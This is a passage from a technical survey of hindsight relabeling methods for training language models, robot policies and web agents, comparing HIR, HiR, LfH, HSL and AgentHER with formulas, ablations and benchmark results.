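Here o_i is the i-th answer in a batch of n, q_i its question and p_i its relabeled instruction. Suppose an answer has probability 0.3 in its own context and 0.1 in each of three others. The fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training cuts the other three probabilities to 0.02, the fraction rises to 0.83 and the loss falls to 0.18. The other contexts usually contain different questions, so the loss compares "correct" with "wrong" directly only when the same question appears in the batch under both instructions.

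Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. They trained FLAN-T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, on 80% of each task and tested it on the rest. The model averaged 26.8% across the tasks before this training, 34.7% with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), 56.2% with imitation of the correct answers alone, and 67.7% with HIR. HIR also beat supervised fine-tuning, which averaged 64.1% even though it trains on the reference solutions. The other methods use only feedback on whether an answer was right.

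The comparison with imitation of correct answers is the most informative, since both methods used the same code and settings. More than half of HIR's lead comes from two tasks, which require the model to track five or seven objects as people swap them. Imitation scored 15.6% with five objects and 10.0% with seven, while HIR scored 61.2% and 42.6%. Random guessing would score 20% and 14%. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions did no better than chance, so a lack of information about failures can't fully explain why the other methods did badly. A smaller model trained with HIR reached 68.3% on the seven-object task, well above the larger model's 42.6%, which suggests that results varied a lot between runs.

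HIR also depended heavily on its training settings. One was label smoothing, a common technique that keeps a model from becoming too certain of its training examples. Without it, HIR's score on a three-object logic task fell from 91.7% to 23.3%, below the untrained model's score. The ablations do not include a version without the contrastive loss.

Failed answers can also be useful without relabeling. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that ended in wrong answers improved models' performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Much of that reasoning was valid before the error. A method that weights examples by how fast the model learns them beat training on correct answers alone by 5.51% on such problems. Some of HIR's advantage may likewise come from training on more reasoning, regardless of the instruction paired with it. An adapted version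 of HIR did badly on robots, as discussed in the next section.

### Conditioning on a verdict

"Generate a wrong answer" gives the judge's verdict on an answer but says nothing about what the answer did achieve. Suppose a model answers request x with distribution π(y|x), and a judge calls answer y good with probability P(good|x,y). If a model perfectly imitates the answers that carry the tag "good", Bayes' rule gives its distribution:

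$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \pi(y \mid x)\, \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares this answer's chance of passing with the average chance. If a model meets both constraints of the harbour request 5% of the time and a program checks them exactly, every passing answer becomes 20 times more probable and every failing answer gets probability 0. Discarding the failures and imitating the rest gives the same distribution. With perfect imitation, training on answers tagged "bad" therefore doesn't improve the answers the model gives under the "good" tag. It can help only because one network learns both, and what it learns from bad answers may affect how it produces good ones.

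The formula is also a special case of the optimal policy from which direct preference optimization (DPO) is derived, with log P(good|x,y) as the reward and β equal to 1. A verdict tag therefore works like reinforcement learning at a fixed strength. For example, suppose 90% of answers are of a common type that satisfies half of all judges, and the other 10% are of a rare type that satisfies every judge. Among the answers tagged "good", 82% are still the common type.

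The failures contain the missing information, because every answer tagged "bad" is of the common type. Dividing the two distributions makes the model's original habits cancel:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x, \text{good})}{\pi(y \mid x, \text{bad})} = \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{1 - P(\text{good} \mid x, y)} \cdot \frac{1 - P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

This ratio depends on how often an answer passes, and no longer on how often the model gives it. It is infinite for the rare type. *Learning from Failures* (2026) defines policies conditioned on success and on failure in this way, and studies when training that contrasts them works better than training on successes alone.

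### From one word to written feedback

In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) train a model on texts that contain a question, then "Bad:" and a poor answer, then "Good:" and a better answer to the same question. The model learns to predict the answers but not the labels. The poor answer is in the context when the model predicts the better one, so the model can learn how they differ. Because the two answers are often similar, the model could also just copy the poor one. To discourage this, the training hides up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random. When people use the model, the prompt ends in "Good".

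Seventy-five human raters compared the resulting summaries with those of other methods. When the alternative was a model trained with one tag per answer, they preferred Chain of Hindsight in 42.3% of comparisons and the single-tag model in 29.6%, with ties in the rest. Showing two answers together therefore helped more than labeling them separately. Raters also preferred Chain of Hindsight to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method at the time, by 45.3% to 30.8%. Replacing the bare labels with fuller phrases made little difference, as 74.3% of those comparisons ended in ties. Liu and colleagues also found that the smallest models did slightly worse with their method than with ordinary fine-tuning. They describe HIR as a chain of length one.

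A verdict can also be a whole sentence. Luo and colleagues replace "good" in the formula with any written feedback c, so that the model learns π(y|x, c). They argue that scores discard too much, because a judge might give 0.8 both to a correct but redundant answer and to a compact one full of typos. They trained such a model, which they call a feedback-conditional policy, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. A small OpenAI model wrote the feedback.

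The model clearly learned to use the tag. Before training, it scored 63.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. After training, it scored 68.5% when asked for good answers with praise in the prompt and 17.1% when asked for bad ones with severe criticism. Feedback that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%.

Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with tags alone scored 28.8%, compared with 30.4% for a model trained only on correct answers. A second stage raised the tagged model's average to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method described earlier. In this stage, the model answers a prompt containing praise, receives new feedback, and trains on the answer paired with that feedback, so it never trains on a poor answer paired with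 the praise that prompted it.

The loop can also reinforce itself. When the praise included words such as "concise", short answers earned more praise for being concise, and training on them made the next answers even shorter. Luo and colleagues had to remove praise about length to keep the answers from shrinking.

### What a verdict leaves untaught

If every answer to a request fails, no example carries the tag "good", and the formula divides by zero. The model must guess from other requests what a good answer would look like, or combine feedback on several partly good answers. Luo and colleagues hope it can combine feedback, and compare this to image generators that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without having seen one. But their first training stage dropped every question for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case that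 hindsight relabeling is meant to handle.

A one-word verdict also doesn't show what went wrong. The 70-word harbour answer and the 40-word one with "boat" are both marked "wrong". Written feedback can distinguish between them, but *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on such feedback may learn to follow criticism even when it is mistaken.

The user's request may not contain the tag at all. In HIR it does, since the original instruction already asks for a correct answer. In most other methods the developer has to add the tag at test time, and the training does little for the request without it. Splitting a model's answers into good and bad doesn't change the mixture of the two:

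$$\pi(y \mid x) = P(\text{good} \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) + P(\text{bad} \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, \text{bad})$$

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), which marked sentences as good or bad during a model's initial training, always supplied the "good" marker when sampling. It suggests that the method reduced the model's capabilities because text without markers was unfamiliar to it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars to study missing tags, and found that the benefit of training with tags depends on whether the prompt contains enough information for the model to infer the missing tag.

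All of these gaps are smaller if the edited context describes what the answer did instead of how the judge rated it. This is simple for arithmetic puzzles. If a prompt asks for an expression equal to 24 and the model writes one equal to 22, the relabeler can change the target to 22. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) does this and mixes the new examples with the original successes. The edited prompt is a real task of the same kind, and no tag is necessary. Most instructions don't contain a number to swap, but many contain a list of constraints.

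### Deleting the constraints that failed

Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR) works on such lists. Kongcheng Zhang and colleagues released it in December 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. It comes from a different group than HIR, although the names are similar and both groups include an author named Zhang. HiR uses reinforcement learning, whereas HIR uses imitation learning.

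Its starting point is the all-or-nothing score, which developers still use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, applies it to 14,000 prompts whose constraints a program can check. HiR keeps this strict score and changes the instruction. In each training step it does the following for every instruction:

1. The model writes m = 6 answers. Programs check the hard constraints, such as length, and another language model judges the soft ones, such as tone. An answer that meets everything gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0.
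2. HiR picks k = 2 of the failed answers to replay.
3. For each of these it deletes the constraints that the answer failed. The task and the satisfied constraints remain.
4. The same answer, paired with the shortened instruction, gets a reward of 1.
5. The model trains on the six original examples and the two replayed ones together.

The answer earns the reward in step 4 because the constraints it failed have been deleted from the instruction. The reward reflects only the listed constraints, so a dull or inaccurate description of a harbour earns it as easily as a good one. Even an answer that failed every constraint would earn it, since only the bare task would remain, which is one reason to choose the answers carefully.

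HiR ranks the failed answers by

$$F(y) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{j} p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j} \; + \; \lambda\, \frac{\text{constraints met}}{\text{all constraints}}, \qquad \lambda = 2 \times 1.05^{\,s}$$

where p_{t,j} is the probability the model gave to token j of its vocabulary at position t, and s counts training steps. The double sum is the entropy of the answer, which is high when the model was unsure what to write. Zhang and colleagues want varied answers early in training and nearly compliant ones later, so the weight λ grows by 5% per step.

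Because the entropy is a sum over tokens, it also favours long answers. Suppose one failed answer has 400 tokens and meets two of six constraints, another has 300 tokens and meets five, and both average 0.5 units of entropy per token. The long answer scores 50 points higher on entropy. At the start, the short answer gains only 1 point for better compliance, so HiR replays the long one. After about 80 steps, λ has passed 100 and the short answer ranks higher. Answers did not get longer over training, so the early preference for length seems to have done no visible harm.

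### One ratio, two instructions

The model wrote the replayed answer for the original instruction x but now trains on it under the shortened instruction x′. HiR accounts for this change of instruction with the mixed importance ratio introduced earlier. For the 50th word of the harbour description, that ratio was already 2 before any learning.

HiR then applies the usual clipping, which ignores any token in a positive-advantage answer whose ratio is already above 1 + ε, where ε is commonly about 0.2. The 50th word therefore contributes nothing to the replayed update. Most of the earlier words are about as likely with the limit as without it, so their ratios stay near 1 and they contribute fully. Clipping thus removes many of the tokens that deleting the constraint made more likely, and most of the remaining text suits both instructions. This should help what the model learns carry over to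 the original request.

Zhang and colleagues found that HiR clips more tokens than ordinary reinforcement learning but still learns faster. They report that the clipped tokens are mostly connecting words with little content. This may be compatible with the account above, but they don't compare the clipped tokens with the constraints that HiR deleted.

The correction is only approximate because it treats each token separately. The tokens before each one also came from the policy under x, so an exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes the same dilemma for a mismatch caused by running a model on one software system and training it on another. Ratios for single tokens leave a bias, while ratios for whole answers vary too much to be useful, much as they did in hindsight policy gradients. Xu and colleagues face this problem with robots, as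 the next section describes.

### Does the answer become less likely under the original request?

Zhang and colleagues claim that HiR learns a preference between instructions as well as between answers. A replayed answer y appears twice in the training data, with a reward of 1 under x′ and 0 under x. They derive an objective with the term

$$\alpha\, \pi(y \mid x') - \beta\, \pi(y \mid x)$$

where α and β are positive. On this account, training raises the answer's probability under the shortened instruction and lowers it under the original, so the model notices the constraint that makes the difference. That would be a direct answer to the worry that training on edited requests spoils the model's response to real ones.

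The signs in this term are right as long as failures get a negative advantage, but the derivation gives β too much weight. The training objective averages the original examples over all six answers and the replayed ones over two. The proof also averages the original copies of the two replayed answers over two, which makes the downward push three times as strong as in training.

The corrected weights matter because the same parameters produce both probabilities. Let a be the weight of the push up under x′ and b the weight of the push down under x. Let c measure how similar the two gradients are, meaning the directions in which the parameters would move to make y more likely under each instruction. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. If the gradients have the same length, and we ignore clipping and the other answers, one small training step changes the log-probabilities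 in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \propto a - bc, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y \mid x) \propto ac - b$$

The answer becomes less likely under the original request only if c is smaller than b/a, which depends on how often the model already succeeds. The table assumes that the algorithm standardises the rewards of the six original and two replayed examples together.

| Original answers that succeed, out of 6 | Push up compared with push down (a/b) | The answer becomes more likely under the original request if c is above |
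|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1 | Never |

Before training, Llama-3.2-3B met every constraint in 35.8% of the prompts, or about two in six, on MulDimIF, a benchmark related to part of HiR's training data. The original and rewritten instructions share the task and most of their constraints, so c is probably well above 0.33. So early in training, HiR probably makes many replayed answers more likely under the original request too, contrary to the claim. The downward push on their probability exceeds the upward push only once the model succeeds most of the time.

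A weaker version of the claim does hold in this calculation. Subtracting one change from the other gives (a + b)(1 − c), which is never negative, so the answer always becomes more probable under the shortened instruction x′ relative to x, even while it becomes more probable under both. Making the answer more probable under both need not be harmful, since it gives partial credit to an answer that meets five of six constraints, which is better than most of what a weak model writes.

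Zhang and colleagues do not report either probability, so their experiments can't settle the question. They do show, in a few examples, that a trained model pays more attention to words in the prompt such as "capital letters". A simple, direct test would be to compare the log-probability of replayed answers under both instructions before and after training.

### How much replay adds

The experiments used about 17,000 instructions with at least five constraints each, and three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. All scores below are the percentage of prompts for which the model met every constraint in the original instruction. The two baselines are reinforcement learning with the strict reward and with the average over constraints. Both trained on eight answers per instruction, the same number as HiR's six original and two replayed examples. "Random replay" is HiR with replayed answers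 chosen at random instead of by ranking. IFEval is the benchmark of program-checked instructions described earlier, IFBench contains 58 new types of constraint, and FollowBench covers constraints on content, situation, style, format and examples.

| Model and benchmark | Start | Strict reward | Average reward | Random replay | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
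| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFEval | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFBench | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FollowBench | 61.5 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 65.1 |

The best-known of these gains, Llama's rise from 71.2 to 83.6 on IFEval, is not all due to relabeling. Reinforcement learning with the average reward reached 79.1, and random replay reached only 79.9. Most of HiR's remaining lead on that benchmark comes from choosing which failures to replay.

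Replay does better when the scores are averaged across all three models and seven benchmarks. The average is 58.0 with the strict reward, 58.8 with the average reward, 60.7 with random replay and 62.0 with HiR. Replay adds 2.7 points to the strict reward it builds on, and the ranking adds another 1.3. HiR had the best score in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B on FollowBench, where both random replay (66.2) and DPO on pairs of answers (66.7) beat HiR (65.1). One exception with such small gaps doesn't show that the ranking does harm there, but several of HiR's leads are no larger.

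Some of the gains are also weaker evidence of improvement than they appear. Llama's score on MulDimIF rose from 35.8 to 84.9, but the training data included material from the same source. The language model that judged soft constraints in training also judged them in the tests, so the trained models may have adapted to the way it judges. IFEval avoids this problem because programs check every answer. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, scores changed by between −2.4 and +2.8 points, so training on shortened instructions did not cause a broad loss of ability.

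HiR's experiments lack a control that isolates the effect of editing the instruction. Replay gives a failed answer a reward of 1 and three times the weight of an original example. Either change might help even if the instruction stayed the same or HiR deleted the wrong constraints. Xu and colleagues ran a similar control in their robot experiments, where training with shuffled instructions produced no learning. HiR also never trains on the opposite of a failed constraint. A later section on preference pairs covers that edit.

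### Writing an instruction for an existing text

Instruction back-translation goes further and writes the whole instruction after the response. A developer takes an existing text, such as an article on how to repair a bicycle tyre, and has a language model write a request that the text would answer. The developer then uses the pair for supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues list back-translation among the usual ways to produce complex instructions. One variant keeps an existing instruction and adds constraints that the response already meets, such as a word count. Adding constraints in this way is roughly the reverse of HiR's deletion.

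The relabeler has the same job here as in HiR, but a person wrote the article, so there is no original request whose response the edit could distort and no failed attempt to reward. The model also learns from writing that may be better than anything it could produce itself. The new instruction can still fail to match the article. If the article ends with an advertisement for a tyre shop and the instruction doesn't mention one, the model learns to add advertisements that nobody requested.

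## What if a model must guess what a failed agent achieved?

Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR) checks an answer against each constraint separately, so it can delete the constraints that the answer failed. A robot's attempt doesn't come with a list of constraints to check. A camera records an arm moving objects around a table, and the relabeler has to infer which instruction the movements fulfilled, if any. It may be wrong.

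Xu and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, to infer what a robot achieved in a failed attempt. Their method, Learning from Hindsight (LfH), relabels attempts while the robot is still training, whereas earlier language relabeling for robots mostly enlarged fixed datasets.

### From a video to a new instruction

The robot makes eight attempts at an instruction such as "put the green container in the bowl". If their average reward is at least 0.8, LfH leaves the group unchanged. Otherwise, it picks one failed attempt at random and gives the vision-language model the video, the original instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. The model first looks for evidence that the gripper touched something, such as an object that tilted or a shadow that changed. If it finds none, it answers "Nothing" and LfH doesn't use the attempt to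 create labels. If the arm handled an object, the model writes an instruction of fewer than 20 words, such as "put the tape in the bowl".

LfH then prompts the same model to judge whether each of the eight attempts completed the new instruction. A "yes" gives a reward of 1 and a "no" gives 0. If the last frame leaves the outcome unclear, the model can answer "unsure", which gives 0.5. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then converts the rewards into advantages as usual. For example, if the model answers "yes" three times, "unsure" twice and "no" three times, the mean reward is 0.5 and the advantages are +1.15, 0 and −1.15, so the unclear attempts have no effect.

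However, in a group without a clear success, LfH can reward doubtful attempts as strongly as clear successes. If the model answers "unsure" (0.5) four times and "no" (0) four times, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.25, so each unclear attempt gets an advantage of +1. Four "yes" answers (1) in place of the "unsure" ones would give the same advantage, because standardising removes the difference between 0.5 and 1.

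The robot trains on the original and relabeled groups together, maximizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} + \lambda \min(\mathcal{L}_{\text{hindsight}},\, c)$$

where λ balances the two parts and c caps the second one, so that a few badly labeled groups can't dominate an update.

### Correcting one step at a time

The robot chose its actions under the original instruction but now trains on them under the new one. The exact correction for this mismatch, from hindsight policy gradients, multiplies the importance ratios of all steps up to the current one. Xu and colleagues calculated these products for their robot and found a median of 1.9 × 10⁻¹². About one in six was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, and the largest 10% carried 68.7% of the total weight. Training with these weights would have depended on a few attempts.

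Such tiny numbers can come from many slight mismatches or a few large ones. The median ratio for a single step was 0.94, and about 436 steps at that ratio would give a product this small. Twelve steps with a ratio of 0.1 are also enough, if the ratios at all the other steps multiply to about 1.

LfH therefore uses only the ratio for the current step, much as HiR does for single tokens. This ratio corrects for how likely the action was in that situation, but not for how likely the robot was to reach it. For example, a robot told to fetch the tape might never have hovered over the green container. The resulting bias is small if both instructions call for similar actions, and a median of 0.94 suggests that they do at a typical step.

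In this case the biased correction worked better. The exact correction and a version that divides the weights by their sum both did worse than GRPO without relabeling. Dividing by the sum had made hindsight policy gradients usable on short tasks, but it wasn't enough for a robot's long sequences of actions.

### Five times fewer attempts

The main tests used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot gets new instructions for familiar scenes. Averaged over four sets of ten tasks, LfH needed 6 training steps to match what GRPO reached after about 30. Every step collects the same number of attempts, so LfH needed about one fifth as many. GRPO could learn from only 20–40% of its groups of attempts, since the rest had nearly uniform rewards, while LfH could use 70–80%. Taking more gradient steps on the same attempts didn't close the gap, and neither did a learned reward for partial progress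 on the original instruction. LfH also improved two other robot models.

This comparison measures each task's gain relative to its starting success rate, so a rise from 1% to 5% counts as a gain of 4, and a rise from 50% to 100% as a gain of 1. The average therefore gives most weight to tasks that started with low success rates, where relabeling has the most failures to work with. Relabeling also saves robot attempts but not computation, because it took about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 GPUs.

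The first section's physical-robot results, 56% and 22% after 160 attempts, come from one training run per method, so the difference is large but could depend partly on the run. The percentages match 18 and 7 successes in 32 trials. The robot had learned nine other tasks from 20 demonstrations each, and at first it often grabbed the tape whatever the instruction. GRPO could only count these attempts as failures. LfH relabeled them with instructions such as "pick up the tape", and this taught the robot which word goes with which object.

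### What did the relabeled attempts teach?

LfH changes both the instruction and the rewards, and either change might help for reasons unrelated to hindsight. Xu and colleagues tested the changes separately, with four training runs per version. Like the paraphrasing test described earlier, keeping the original instruction and letting the vision-language model score the attempts barely improved on GRPO. Random rewards, which give every group a training signal but no information, also added little. The benefit therefore depends on having both a new instruction and rewards that fit it.

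On the "close the microwave" task, success ended at 0% instead of 94% when the labels were shuffled among the attempts. Shuffling left the attempts, rewards and advantages unchanged, so the test isolates the effect of matching labels to attempts. But shuffling also adds wrong labels, rather than only removing correct ones. For example, an attempt that put a mug in the microwave might have trained the robot under "pull the microwave door open". The test shows how much the labels' accuracy matters, but not how many wrong labels LfH would tolerate.

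The robot learned to act differently when told to close the microwave than when told to put the mug in it. Under "close the microwave", its success rose from 0% to 94% while mug-directed behaviour fell to 0%. Even correct labels could have done harm on this task, because many of them described putting the mug in the microwave, and the robot might have learned to reach for the mug whenever it saw a microwave.

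Relabeling may not have taught this distinction. LfH also trains on the original instruction, and once a few attempts at it succeed, attempts in which the agent goes for the mug get a negative advantage. Relabeling may have produced the first successes, and the original reward may then have trained the agent to stop going for the mug. Measuring how often the agent goes for the mug before its first success would distinguish between these explanations.

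In the earlier test where Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR) reached 1.5% and GRPO 22.8%, LfH reached 29.1%. LfH also trains on hindsight instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain HIR's failure. Unlike HIR, LfH compares eight attempts and learns from the worse ones too. Its lead over plain GRPO is only 6.3 points.

LfH also needs failures that differ from each other. If the robot approaches the same mug in the same way eight times, there is only one behaviour to describe. Adding noise to the robot's actions helped until the attempts became incoherent. Using the 0.8 threshold to choose which groups to relabel worked better than relabeling every group or only those in which nearly every attempt failed.

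### Every goal in a text log

Agents that work through text leave a written log, which is easier to interpret than a video. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL) for such agents. A 70-billion-parameter language model reads each log and lists every goal the agent achieved, including intermediate goals in successful attempts. For each goal, HSL cuts the log at the step where the agent reached it and trains a 1-billion-parameter agent to imitate the steps up to that point, with that goal as the instruction. HSL mixes these examples with ordinary demonstrations.

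Most of the tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. An agent told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet might instead put a mug in the fridge, which is a valid chore of another kind. When the large model attempted the chores itself, it completed 34% in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones. Li and colleagues checked 200 of its labels by hand and found 180 correct. The model was much better at recognising what an agent had done than at doing the chores, although the relabeling prompt helped by listing the six kinds of goal that ALFWorld allows.

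A log can be a bad demonstration even if its label is correct. The agent that ended up with a mug in the fridge may have spent twenty steps looking for a cup. A model trained to imitate the whole log would learn to wander around before putting a mug away.

HSL has two remedies. The large model first marks each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal. Irrelevant actions stay in the history that the agent reads, but the loss skips them, so the agent doesn't learn to produce them. HSL then samples examples with the weight

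$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.8} n$$

where n is the number of relevant actions and T the total number. The fraction favours direct routes, and the second n favours long tasks, which are usually harder. Ten relevant actions in a log of 12 get a weight of 8.6. The same ten in a log of 30 get 4.2, and a perfect three-step task gets 3.

The table shows success rates in ALFWorld rooms that were absent from the training data.

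| Training | 800 demonstrations | More than 3,200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 55.2% | 78.4% |
| HSL | 83.6% | 97.8% |
| HSL with equal weights | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| HSL without masking | 58.2% | 90.3% |
| Relabeling only the last goal of failed attempts | 67.9% | 70.2% |

With few demonstrations, nearly all of HSL's benefit depends on masking. In familiar rooms, HSL without masking scored 62.9%, the same as no relabeling. Masking matters less with more demonstrations, probably because a better agent wanders less.

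The last row is more surprising, because with all the demonstrations, relabeling only failures did worse than not relabeling. A good agent rarely fails, so there were few failed logs to learn from. Relabeling successful groups did harm in LfH, which seems to conflict with this result, but LfH already learns from successes through the original reward. HSL has no such reward and would discard the agent's successes if it didn't relabel them. HSL also collects several goals from one log, while LfH replaces one instruction with another.

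HSL's advantage persisted over three training runs, in which it averaged 96.3% in new rooms, compared with 75.9% for demonstrations alone. The advantage was smaller on WebShop, a simulated online shop where each attempt ends with one purchase and can achieve only one goal. HSL raised the score there from 62.6 to 66.5 out of 100.

Accidental successes are also mostly on easy goals. Putting an object somewhere was the most common relabeled goal, while examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5%. With 800 demonstrations, the agent succeeded at the examining task only 55% of the time. Reweighting can increase the influence of rare examples, but it can't add examples of goals the agent never reaches. Masking irrelevant actions also leaves in actions that are relevant but inefficient. Li and colleagues give the example of buying several items one at a time instead of paying for them together.

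### A gate for doubtful goals

Real websites don't come with a list of six possible goals, so *AgentHER* lets a language model write any request that fits the log. This requires a stricter check. *AgentHER* first drops logs with serious faults, such as invented observations. GPT-4o mini then writes a new goal and rates its own confidence from 0 to 1. If the rating reaches a threshold (0.5 worked best), a second model from a different developer rates the goal independently. The goal enters the training data if both ratings pass, and GPT-4o mini gets up to three tries.

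*AgentHER* tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. None of these tasks were used in training. The model completed 17.8% of them when trained only on successful logs, and adding relabeled failures raised this to 26.5%. Without the confidence threshold, the share of invalid goals rose from 2.9% to 15.0% and the completion rate fell to 22.3%. *AgentHER* also builds preference pairs from the old and new goals, which the next section explains.

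Some of the gain doesn't depend on correct goals. When the failed logs were paired with random prompts, the model still completed 20.4% of the tasks, 2.6 points more than with successes alone. An agent may learn how pages and commands work from a web log whatever goal accompanies it, whereas the robot learned nothing about closing a microwave from shuffled instructions.

Human raters judged 97.1% of the accepted WebArena goals valid. This is surprisingly high, because GPT-4o mini is not a good judge of web agents. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language-model judges with expert reviews of 1,302 logs. No judge reached 70% precision (the share of declared successes that were real), and GPT-4o mini reached 61.5% to 64.5%. On a sample of the same logs, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that newer general language models were stricter, with 77–89% precision,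 but they identified only 35–65% of the real successes.

The two findings are compatible, because precision depends on how many candidates are good. GPT-4o mini recognised 86% of the real successes at a precision of 61.5%. If 32% of the logs were successes, as in the later sample, the model must have accepted about a quarter of the failures. A goal written to fit a log is much more likely to be valid, and 85% of those in *AgentHER* were valid even without the threshold. With the same error rates, about 95% of the goals a judge accepted would be valid. High precision in *AgentHER* therefore doesn't mean the judge could tell good attempts from bad ones elsewhere.

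The gate can also let a doubtful goal into the training data unchecked. If all three tries fail, the published algorithm can fall back on a goal that the first model rated between 0.4 and 0.5, without sending it to the second model. Yet a goal that the first model rated 0.9 stays out if the second model rejects it.

In one of the paper's own examples, both models missed an agent's mistake. A user asked for a software project's open issues that had not been updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for recent updates, got 8, and reported that none were stale. The other three were stale, and AgentHER's diagnosis that no issue matched the request repeats the mistake. The new goal asks for all open issues with their labels and dates, and both models accepted it with high confidence. But the log still contains the needless filter and ends with a summary of 8 issues, so an agent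 that imitates it learns to leave out three of the issues the user asked for.

### Invented achievements and empty labels

Some labels describe things that never happened. In one LfH example, a robot's original instruction was to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the relabeled instruction was to pour the bottle's contents into the bowl. In HSL, the large model labeled an agent as having put a cool tomato in the fridge when it had only cooled the tomato. Both labels add an event that makes the account more complete and plausible.

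*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) shows how common such errors are on video. It tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts, asking only whether each attempt had succeeded. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on precise contact between parts. The first question in LfH's prompt is about contact, so its filter relies on evidence that these models interpret poorly. LfH's own relabeler was not among the 13, but a smaller model from the same family scored 0.69.

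The errors also tend to be false claims of success. Navasardyan and colleagues read one model's reasoning and found that it often identified an ambiguity and then declared success anyway. In one video, an apple falls on its way to a bowl, but the model described it as clearly visible inside the bowl. Wrong answers came with longer reasoning than right ones, so more reasoning didn't seem to help.

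LfH is partly protected against invented achievements because it scores the attempts in a separate query. If no attempt poured any wine and the model detects this, every reward is 0 and the label has no effect. But the same model wrote the label and may repeat its mistake. The results of *AgentHER* suggest that checking with a different model works better. The share of invalid goals was 5.9% with a single judge, 4.4% when one model judged twice, and 2.9% with two different models.

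The wording of a label can also change the verdict. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) scored the same robot attempts under several phrasings of the same goal. A model of the family and size that LfH uses judged 20–26% of attempts successes under one phrasing and failures under another. LfH's shared instruction helps because its phrasing changes the advantages only if it affects the scores of some of the eight attempts more than others.

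Models trained specifically to score robots were much more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. For example, RoboReward-8B gave contradictory verdicts on only 3–11% of attempts in tests by Jeung and colleagues, but its balanced accuracy in *FailBench* was only 0.62, lower than that of the general model it was based on.

A label can also be true but too generic to teach anything. For example, "move an object" fits almost every attempt in which the arm touched something. This does little harm in LfH, because all eight attempts would get a reward of 1 and the group would drop out of the update. Imitation would still train on these attempts, because it treats every example as a success regardless of the instruction. *AgentHER* therefore tells its relabeler to match the complexity of the original request.

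Letting the model abstain reduces these errors but discards some data. LfH learned more slowly when Xu and colleagues removed "Nothing", "unsure" or the list of objects from its prompts. Without "Nothing", the model gives even an idle arm an instruction, and the attempt counts as a success at something. *VLAW* (2026) found plain yes-or-no verdicts on robot videos too optimistic, so it accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the number of false successes. But strict filters also reject good labels. Human raters judged that 38.7% of the WebArena goals rejected by AgentHER's filter were valid.

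Another way to check a label is to run the agent again. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) rewrite the task of a failed attempt and have the agent attempt the new task from the start. About half of the failures become successes, which the system uses to write reusable advice for the agent instead of training it. The new attempt follows the new instruction from its first step, so it needs no importance ratio and is less likely to contain detours from the old goal. A second failure is harder to interpret, because the label may be wrong or the agent may have failed again. Each check also requires another attempt, which is easy in a spreadsheet but harder on a physical robot, where relabeling was meant to save attempts.

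## What changes when a preference pair is made by editing the prompt?

Relabeling a failed attempt as a success gives the model an example that fits the edited prompt. A preference pair adds an example that fits less well, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the difference between the two. Developers can edit the prompt that both responses share, or give each response a different prompt. Using different prompts creates a mathematical problem, because the normalizing term log Z(x) cancels only when both sides share a prompt.

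### Reversing the constraints that the winner broke

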